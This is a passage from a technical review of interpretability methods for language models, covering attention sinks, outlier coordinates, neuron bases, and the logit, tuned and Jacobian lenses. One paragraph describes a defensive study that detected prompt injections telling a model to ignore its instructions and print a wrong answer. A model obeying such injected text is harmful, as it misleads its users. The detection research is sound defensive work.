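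Kaul and colleagues trace the sink to the softmax function in attention. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Their modified function, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can add up to less than 1. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using it with OrthoAdam cut the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention from 65 to 3 per cent.

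If attention causes the extreme values at the first token and the optimiser causes the outliers elsewhere, each remedy should fix the problem it targets. The results for two models with 130 million parameters only partly support this. The figures are kurtosis values for the first token and for all later tokens.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
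|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The two remedies worked fairly independently in the GPT-2 model, but in the Llama model OrthoAdam had no effect until it was combined with softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues' claim that the two phenomena are unrelated therefore looks too strong.

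### Lengths, cosines and averages

Large coordinates matter even to a researcher who never reads coordinates individually, because they dominate most summaries of a state. In the earlier example, 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one has a size of 20, so the squared length is about 1,279 + 400 = 1,679, and the large coordinate contributes 24 per cent of it.

When two unrelated states share this outlier, their other coordinates roughly cancel in the dot product, leaving 400. Their cosine similarity is then 400/1,679, or 0.24, when it should be near 0. With five shared outliers of the same size, it would be 0.61. Any two first-token states that share a massive activation of 1,000 have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, whatever the texts are about.

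Very large values also distort averages. Suppose a researcher averages the states over a text of 100 tokens, and the first token's state has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate. The average in that coordinate is 10. Ordinary values with random signs average out to about 0.1, so this coordinate makes up nearly 90 per cent of the average's squared length, and the average mostly reflects the first token rather than the whole text.

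The misleading cosine of 0.24 comes from a direction that all the states share, so the remedy is to subtract the average state before comparing them. An outlier that is always 20 then vanishes, and one that varies leaves only its variation. Nalagatla does this in *Bag of Dims*, in a search for features without labels, because coordinates that are nearly always positive or nearly always negative would otherwise determine which tokens look alike. Rotating the states would bring the kurtosis down to 3 but leave the 0.24 unchanged, because a rotation preserves lengths and cosines.

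A researcher has to remove the first token, and any other position with a massive activation, before computing the average. If the average includes the first token with its 1,000, subtracting the average puts −10 into that coordinate of all 99 other states and gives them a new false resemblance, a cosine of about 0.07. For outliers that vary a lot, the researcher can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation or leave the worst coordinates out of the comparison. These steps only correct the measurement, but Macocco and colleagues found that deleting the same coordinates while the model runs can damage it.

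### Reading features from signs

*Bag of Dims* goes much further than the work discussed so far and claims that ordinary coordinates are meaningful too. According to Nalagatla, a coordinate's sign encodes content and its size encodes confidence, so one can read features from the signs alone, without learned directions.

The method is simple. Nalagatla runs every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and records the signs of its state at one layer. For a category such as animals, 50 example tokens show which coordinates tend to have a different sign for animals than for other tokens. The feature is the list of those coordinates with their expected signs, and a new token's score is the share of them on which it agrees. Over 175 categories in four language models, the average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random member of the category outscores a random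 non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.)

That is an impressive result for counting signs, but single coordinates do much less well. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best coordinate for a category had an average AUC of 0.80, the score it would get if it were positive for, say, 80 per cent of animals and 20 per cent of everything else. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, that would mean almost 50,000 false positives. The high scores come from combining hundreds of coordinates, and a long list of coordinates with a plus or minus for each is effectively a direction. The interventions are consistent with this. Flipping the signs of some 200 to 500 coordinates on a feature's list suppressed the model's tendency to produce words from the category, but flipping one or a small group had no effect.

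Showing that the axes themselves matter would require rotating the states at random and repeating the analysis. Nalagatla's controls for the main experiments do not include this. They consist of shuffling the signs, picking random example tokens, using untrained models, substituting random or shuffled weights, and flipping random coordinates. These controls show that the categories are not due to chance and that training produced them, but both findings would hold even if the features lay along arbitrary directions.

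Sign counting should also work after a rotation. Two states at an angle θ have the same sign on an average of 1 − θ/180° of randomly chosen axes. For unrelated states, which are at 90 degrees, that is half the axes. For states with a cosine of 0.2, it is 56.4 per cent. With 2,560 axes, the margin of chance is about 1 percentage point, so the difference is easy to detect. If animal words have somewhat similar states, their signs will match more often than chance along almost any set of axes.

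A model's predictions partly survive when every value in its final state is replaced by its sign, +1 or −1. The original top choice stayed among the top five 60 to 93 per cent of the time. For normally distributed coordinates, the vector of signs has a cosine of √(2/π), about 0.8, with the original. A random rotation makes the coordinates roughly normal, so the signs would keep most of the direction after a rotation too.

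Nalagatla's other evidence has the same weakness. Pairs of coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of information on average, but hundreds of coordinates could respond together to a category that covers a tiny part of the vocabulary and would barely raise that average. A trained probe gives almost every informative coordinate the same sign as the counting method does. One would expect this in any basis, since a coordinate that is usually positive for animals is useful evidence for animals.

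Nalagatla trained a toy model to represent 24 features in 20 dimensions, and sign counting recovered 23 of them. The model's output depends on its weights only through WᵀW, and replacing W with QW, for any rotation Q, leaves that product unchanged, so the architecture favours no axes. Reading features from signs evidently doesn't require them to lie on the axes. The method may still be a useful detector that takes little compute, and a rotation test could show that the original axes work better than random ones.

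### Neurons and the basis that layers share

Late in 2026 several researchers returned to reading a model through its MLP neurons, which do have natural axes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If the neuron has a clear function, that vector is a direction with a known meaning, obtained without training anything. The vector usually has nonzero entries in all the residual stream's coordinates, and rotating the residual stream rotates the vector too.

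Researchers disagree about whether neurons have clear functions. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90 per cent do in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but noted that the figure depends on the cutoff for a clear function. In November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

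*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number matters more for reading the residual stream, because hundreds of thousands of vectors go into a state with a few thousand coordinates. Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, the stream could not give each one its own axis.

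Shone and Dunlap (2026) report the finding that concerns the residual stream most directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, so in this sense the layers share a basis. They interpreted the vectors with the J-lens, the readout from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that lists the words a state makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

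Layers can share a basis even if its individual coordinates have no meaning. For example, if "plural" lies along (0.6, 0.8) at every layer of a two-dimensional stream, all layers use the same direction for it, but neither coordinate stands for "plural". Coordinates can also be meaningful without being shared. If "plural" lies along (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0, 1) at layer 6, a single coordinate stands for it at each layer, but that coordinate differs between the layers. Moving outputs from layer to layer, as Shone and Dunlap did, can therefore reveal a shared basis but can't show that its axes are meaningful, because rotating the whole model changes every coordinate and still leaves the basis shared.

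*Bag of Dims* describes something like the second case. For a given category, the lists of coordinates at different layers overlapped no more than chance would predict, and Nalagatla concludes that each layer rewrites the stream in its own coordinates. This is hard to reconcile with the moved neurons, and also with the architecture, since each state is the previous one plus an update, so at least neighbouring layers should have much in common. Moving an output tests whether layers share coordinates more directly than comparing lists that depend on a cut-off. The answer matters for the logit lens, which works only to the extent that they do.

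## Reading a state with the model's own output layer

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. It applies the model's last normalisation and its unembedding to the state at layer l, and turns the scores into probabilities:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Applying the model's output layer to a state gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few. At the last layer, the result is the model's prediction. At an earlier layer, it is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training, so anyone who can run a model and copy its states can try it.

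*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the readout of the layer 20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely next word after "Tower", so the state seems to contain something the model knows about the landmark.

### GPT-2 in 2020

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The post applies it to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and states of 1,600 numbers, as the model reads the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right kind, and the guesses then improved. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the model first favoured "autoreceptor" and then "autoregressive". After "model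 with 175", an early guess of "million" gave way to a comma, but the right answer was "billion". In most cases, the model's final choice already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

nostalgebraist had expected early readouts to resemble the input token and late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead the input token lost its place at the top after the first layer. The post suggests, as a speculation, that GPT-2 converts each word almost at once into guesses about the next one and then refines them.

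One example fit less well. The text contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. Perhaps the state at the second "say" held the word in a form that the lens can't show, or perhaps attention copied it from the earlier position only in those last layers. The readout can't distinguish the two, but the post reports that the input token stayed unusually prominent at the first "plasma", which fits the second explanation.

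### Why the idea is plausible

Because layers only ever add to the state, the final scores split into two parts if we ignore normalisation:

W_U h_final = W_U hₗ + W_U (sum of later updates)

The logit lens shows the first part. Whether that is informative depends on how much the later updates change. nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect gradual change. First, a layer in a residual network only has to learn what to add, so it can easily leave most of the state alone. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers. A change that takes a weight of 1 in a single layer incurs a penalty of 1, but splitting it equally across ten layers reduces the penalty to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

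Experiments in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) support this picture. Deleting a single layer from Pythia 6.9B did serious damage only when it was the first layer. At every layer, the update pointed in a direction that improved the prediction at least 95 per cent of the time, though only slightly.

### The assumption

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept at layer l already lies along the direction it will have at the output. For "basketball", that direction is the word's row in W_U, because the lens scores the word by taking the dot product of the normalised state with that row.

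The lens can give the wrong word when later layers change a vector's direction. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the output layer's row for "basketball" is (1, 0) and its row for "baseball" is (0, 1). A middle layer stores basketball along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers turn this into (1, 0). The model will answer "basketball", but at the middle layer the lens scores "basketball" 0.6 and "baseball" 0.8, so its top word is plausible but wrong. If the later layers had only made the vector longer, the lens would have ranked the two words correctly.

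Neurons' output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the assumption often holds approximately. The Jacobian lens measures how directions change on the way to the output instead of relying on this assumption.

### Where the logit lens fails

Failure is most common in early layers. In Llama 2, for example, the readouts in the first half of the layers are close to uniform over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a maximum of 15. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions on their example text before layer 21 of 32.

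The lens also favours some tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final output, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical.) The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By contrast, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word near the top of a readout may therefore have little to do with the token in question, so it helps to check whether the word also appears for unrelated texts.

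The method hardly works in some model families. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, the opposite of what happened in GPT-2. Including the model's last layer in the lens helped only partly with GPT-Neo.

The readout is also limited to single tokens. Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so no row of W_U stands for the building. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one participant gave a smaller Llama model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Some intermediate readouts had "steward" near the top, and the final one was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A reader has to guess what such fragments mean. Many features have no natural word, and even when one exists, the model need not store the feature along that word's row. The state at "Jordan"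 could represent "is a surname" without "surname" appearing in the readout.

Also, the unembedding is trained to predict the next token, but researchers often want to know what the model represents about the current one. At "Jordan", the last layers must produce something like "plays" or "was", so their readouts will reflect that prediction. "Basketball" might therefore appear only in the layers between the early ones, whose readouts are noisy, and the last ones, whose readouts are about the next word.

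### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch between layers by training a small translator for each one. The tuned lens first multiplies the state by a matrix Aₗ and adds a vector bₗ, then applies the usual output layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The vector bₗ approximates what later layers add on average. If those layers add much the same vector to every state, the unembedding may depend on that vector, but the logit lens leaves it out. The matrix Aₗ converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer. In the basketball example, it would turn (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0). Earlier layers need more conversion, because the pattern of variation among states changes gradually from layer to layer.

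Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. The translators initially leave the state unchanged and train for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the same recipe for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

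The tuned lens is clearly better than the logit lens on the measure it is trained on. It had lower perplexity in all the model families tested and much smaller bias, and it gave readable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA 13B.

Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens in two applications. In the first, they recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and correlated this with how long the model had taken to learn the answer in training. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. In the second, they looked for prompt injections, which here were messages telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They used a detector trained only on normal prompts, which examined how the predictions changed from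 layer to layer. On a task of judging film reviews, it reached an AUC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. However, a detector that used a single middle layer's state directly, with no lens, also reached 1.00 on that task and did about as well overall.

The gain doesn't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to positions where a language model receives parts of an image instead of words. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points in one of four combinations of language model and image encoder and lowered it in the other three.

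### Causal basis extraction

A trained translator might rely on patterns in the state that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues devised causal basis extraction to check this. The procedure finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then tests whether they matter to the model:

1. Choose a direction v of length one. In every state, replace the component along v with its average over the dataset, which removes whatever that component said about the particular input.
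2. Measure how much the lens's output changes, as an average KL divergence. This is the influence of v on the lens.
3. Search for the v with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.
4. Erase each of these directions from the states during an ordinary run, and measure how much the model's final output changes.

A component may be large in every state and act as a constant. Setting it to zero would then disrupt the model even if the component carried no information about the input. Replacing it with its average avoids this.

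At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, six layers before the output, directions that strongly influenced the lens also tended to strongly influence the model (the rank correlation was 0.89), and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on patterns irrelevant to the model, at least at that depth. It is weaker evidence that the lens outputs the right words, because the lens and the model can depend on the same direction but use it differently.

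A second test addressed this by replacing the state's values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then measuring how similarly the lens's and the model's predictions changed. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### When the lens supplies the answer

Because the lens is trained to match the model's final output, it may learn to give the model's answer at layer 10 even when the state there doesn't contain enough information to determine it. These tests don't rule that out. Suppose the state shows only that the next word will be a colour. If "red" is the most common colour in such contexts, the best prediction is "red", and the lens will return it before the model has computed which colour is right.

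*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that the model answers by going from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until about 58 per cent, then "Mars", and then "red". "Mars" also appeared in some of the tuned lens's lists, but below predictions of the answer.

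The researchers then compared the methods on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens did, even though it best predicted the model's output at every depth. In two of the sets, it recovered almost none. The next token at the chosen position was a full stop in one set and a line break in the other, so a lens built to predict the next token could do so without showing the concept.

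In roughly the first third of the network, they traced nearly all the tuned lens's advantage to the added vector bₗ. Without it, the readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. Since bₗ is the same for every input, it can't carry information about a particular token. Some of the tuned lens's lower perplexity and bias in early layers may therefore come from guessing common words, which predicts better than noise but reveals no more about the state.

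An early correct answer from the tuned lens therefore can't establish that factual information emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests, though that may sometimes be true. The inference is common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, concludes from the tuned lens that this often happens. A fairer test would use questions whose answer is an unusual member of its category. If the lens gives "red" early on when the model eventually answers "violet", "red" came from the translator.

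A word's absence from the readout also doesn't show that the model skipped a step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* uses a tuned lens and a trained probe to look for the middle link in two-step questions. The lens tended to miss this kind of content in Sonnet 4.5, so its failures to find these links deserve little weight.

### What the token scores leave out

The unembedding need not destroy much information. In GPT-2 it turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, and the full set of scores normally determines the normalised state. Information is lost when someone looks at only a few of the scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in three models that accept images. They showed each model a scene of coloured objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes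 to recover facts about the scene from the state, from tuned-lens scores and from the model's final scores.

These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns give accuracy for the object in the question, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe could see | Colour | Material | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
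| The state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for two tokens | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Final scores for as many tokens as there are values in the tuned-lens row | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Final scores for 7.5 times as many tokens | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The probes recovered almost nothing about the object from the final scores for two tokens, but nearly as much from the scores for several hundred tokens as from the state itself. As the number of scores fell, the probes first lost details of the other objects, which the question didn't mention. The question often names the colour, which makes some of the successes less surprising, but the probes also recovered properties of the object that the question left out, though less accurately.

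A person may still be unable to read the object's material from a list of tokens, because a probe can combine small differences in the scores of hundreds of words, none of which has to be "metal" or "rubber". When the probes used only the 20 highest scores, which is all that users of several commercial models see, accuracy for colour was at most 0.48. A short readout can therefore omit a fact that is present in both the state and the full set of scores.

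### English words in the middle layers

A legible readout can also mislead. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate. For "fleur", the model correctly answered "花", but the logit lens returned "flower" in the middle layers. Across all the words tested, neither the English nor the Chinese answer had noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The probability of the English answer then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese answer overtook it only near the end.

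Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers operate on concepts that are not specific to any language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The alternative is that the model translates the French into English, processes it in English, and then translates the result into Chinese. Almost 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese, so a bias towards English would be unsurprising.

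The logit lens can't separate the two explanations because it has to return tokens, and no token stands for the language-neutral concept of a flower. Softmax also turns a modest difference in logits into a large difference in probability. If the state's dot product is 12 with the row for "flower" and 9 with the row for "花", "flower" gets e³, or about 20, times as much probability. The readout looks overwhelmingly English, even though the state has a large dot product with both rows.

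*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that the effect seems to depend on a word's part of speech and was weaker in Aya-23-35B, a model built for many languages, than in Gemma 2 27B. Steering also worked better with directions taken from English text, which suggests that the English bias affects the model's behavior as well as the lens's output. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the logit lens and patching both point to a default towards English and the Latin script in the middle layers. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33.

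How English a state looks also depends on the method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) read the same states with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a third method, which fitted a cluster of states for each language at each layer and found which cluster a new state most resembled. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens may favour that language because of how it is trained. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because training it to match a Chinese output would "optimize away" any English in the intermediate layers. The clusters are biased towards the input language because they are fitted to states produced by text in each language. Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method is right.

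Interventions give more direct evidence about the two explanations. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patching experiments that changed the output language without changing the concept, and the concept without changing the language. If the model had to represent "fleur" as an English word first, the language and the concept should be harder to change separately. The "flower" in the middle layers is therefore better evidence that the model has identified the concept than that it is using English.

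## Reading a state by its average effect on later words

The logit lens can return the wrong word when later layers change a vector's direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for this by measuring the change. It estimates how the model's output, at this position and later ones, would respond if the state moved slightly in some direction.

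### From one small change to an average

Take the state at layer l and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions. At each position t' from t onwards, the final state moves by approximately

(∂h_final,t' / ∂hₗ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a square matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the earlier state.

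A Jacobian depends on the text. A little more "basketball" in the state at "Jordan" might make "dunk" more likely in a match report and change almost nothing in a list of surnames. To find what a direction does in general, the Anthropic researchers average over many texts and positions:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂hₗ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output layer:

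J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, the top words on the list are those the state tends to make the model say, on average across contexts.

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole state. If μ is the average state at that layer, then Jₗh = Jₗ(h − μ) + Jₗμ. The last term is the same for every token, so it can make a word rank high regardless of the text, as can happen with the logit lens.

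### Fitting the matrix

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can find the derivative of one number with respect to every state in the network in a single backward pass. The fitting algorithm uses this:

1. Run a prompt through the model and store the states at every layer and position.
2. Pick coordinate i of the final state and add up its values over all positions.
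3. Run a backward pass from that sum. At layer l and position t, this gives row i of the Jacobian, summed over all positions t' ≥ t. Positions before t contribute nothing, because information only moves forward.
4. Repeat for every coordinate, and average the results over positions t.
5. Average the matrices over all prompts.

The algorithm sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, their results differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

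The standard version uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 128,000 tokens in total, compared with 65 million for the tuned lens. However, each prompt needs one backward pass per coordinate, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs about 4.1 million passes in total, which can be run in batches. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and the other 990 brought modest gains. Once Jₗ is fitted, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication.

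Some Jacobians are far larger than the rest and can distort the average. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the published code therefore skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which act as attention sinks. For Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last one, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

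### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words. The row of W_U for "France" is (1, 0), and the row for "wine" is (0, 1). The layers after layer l swap the two coordinates, so

Jₗ = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The state at layer l is h = (0, 3).

The logit lens applies W_U to the state as it stands, which gives scores of 0 for "France" and 3 for "wine". RMSNorm reduces the 3 to 1.41, and softmax then gives "wine" a probability of 80 per cent.

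The J-lens first computes Jₗh = (3, 0). The scores are now 3 for "France" and 0 for "wine", so "France" gets the 80 per cent. The model will also favour "France", because its later layers perform the same swap.

One can also apply the matrix to the words instead of the state. Each row of W_U Jₗ is the J-lens vector for one token at layer l, here (0, 1) for "France" and (1, 0) for "wine". The dot product of the state with a token's vector is the token's score before normalisation.

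### Derivatives and regressions

The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but it obtains the matrix by fitting predictions, much as a regression does. A regression finds the best guess at the output given the state, whereas a derivative gives the change in the output when only the state changes. The regression and the derivative can differ for two reasons.

Regressing the output on a state can mislead because the output also depends on other positions. Suppose a state contains an amount x of "sport", and the state at an earlier position contains an amount z of "basketball". A later attention head copies z to the output, and nothing reads x. In texts about sport, both tend to be high, so that z is 0.8x on average. Regressing the output on x then gives a slope of 0.8, although the derivative with respect to x is 0, and a lens built from the regression would return "basketball"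 for a state that contains only "sport".

The other reason is that later layers can act as switches. Let m be the amount of "Mars" in a state, always either 0 or 1, and suppose a later layer adds 1 to the score for "red" whenever m is above 0.5. A regression gives "red" a slope of 1, but the derivative is 0 because a tiny change in m never crosses the threshold. The residual connection also passes "Mars" to the output, with a derivative of 1. A regression would therefore list both words at this layer, but the J-lens would list only "Mars".

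This resembles what happened in Sonnet 4.5 on the question whose answer goes through "Mars" to "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens skipped ahead. But the same property can make the J-lens miss features that the model depends on. If later layers use a feature only through switches, the average derivative may be close to zero.

The J-lens recovered more intermediate concepts than either the logit lens or the tuned lens on the six sets of prompts where the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and large for translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelt words. The measure was lenient because a concept counted if it ranked high at any layer. Every concept was also a single token, which suits all three methods. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst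 of the three at predicting the next token. The Anthropic researchers consider this "a feature rather than a defect" because they want to see the steps of a computation as well as its result.

### Why later positions count

Because the lens counts effects at later positions, it can rank "basketball" high at "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, but it can affect the output once attention has carried it forward.

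The Anthropic researchers tested versions of the J-lens that used only the current position, only later positions, or fixed attention weights. They describe the results as fairly consistent, but the versions restricted to the current position recovered only slightly more concepts than the logit lens, which suggests that later positions account for much of the J-lens's advantage.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. For each prompt, they counted the layer and position combinations where the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The table gives the average over six tasks and the results for two of them.

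| Jacobians included in the average | All six tasks | Two-step questions | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Current position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| Largest 20 per cent | 22.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Largest 1 per cent | 16.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |

Later positions alone did as well as the full average on two-step questions but only about half as well on order of operations, where the current position alone matched the full average. The last two rows concern the size of the Jacobians. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. These are mostly pairs in which t' is at or near t, plus a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many. Averaging only the largest 20 per cent worked better than averaging everything, perhaps because the rest add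 mostly noise. However, the count is higher for a lens that shows the concept often, and isn't reduced when the lens shows the concept where it doesn't belong.

### The J-space

A ranked list doesn't say how much of the state it accounts for. To measure this, the Anthropic researchers tried to rebuild states from J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can span the whole space, and one could then write any state as a combination of them in many different ways. They therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. The J-space at a layer is the set of all sums

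c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0

where the v's are the J-lens vectors of any k tokens, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of a state is the point in this set closest to it. A greedy search finds it approximately.

In the two-word example with k = 1, the J-space consists of the positive halves of the two axes. The state (0, 3) lies on one of them, so its J-space component is the whole state. The state (2, 2) lies on neither, and the closest points to it in the J-space are (2, 0) and (0, 2), each of which accounts for half of its squared length.

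To estimate how many J-lens vectors a real state uses, the researchers kept adding them until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25. Many of these can belong to one idea. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout at the following comma already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few words, including members the model hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. A word may therefore appear in the readout because its category is active, even if the text hasn't mentioned it.

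These 25 or so vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance of the states beyond what the same number of random directions explained. By this measure, at least nine-tenths of the variation lies outside the J-space. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split states into features, found few features with directions close to the J-space. The others mostly represented low-level properties, such as syntax and bookkeeping.

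The nine-tenths of the variance that the lens misses isn't necessarily nine-tenths of what the model represents about a token. Variance measures how much the numbers move, and a few outlier coordinates can contribute a lot of it while carrying little information. A component with a small share of the variance can also have a large effect. The Anthropic researchers argue that the J-space works like the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, a small store of information that many processes can use, and their interventions suggest that it plays a large role in what the model can report.

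The 10 per cent figure also depends on using J-lens vectors, which are reading directions, as building blocks. Suppose earlier layers write "France" along (0.6, 0.8), but later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The J-lens vector for "France" is then (0, 1), and the J-space component of the state is (0, 0.8). This component covers 64 per cent of the state's squared length and leaves 36 per cent unexplained, even though the state represents only "France". Some of the unexplained variance in real states may have the same cause.

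### What averaging selects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that in four open models, the average Jacobian has a clearly different profile of strong and weak directions from the individual Jacobians. They then work out which directions remain after averaging.

Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, the number of tokens between the state and the output it affects. Kv is then the effect of a small step along direction v. Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities:

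- magnitude, a: the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
- lag coherence, ρ_τ: average Kv over the lags within each context, take the length of each result, average these lengths over contexts, and divide by a. It is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token and falls if the effects cancel.
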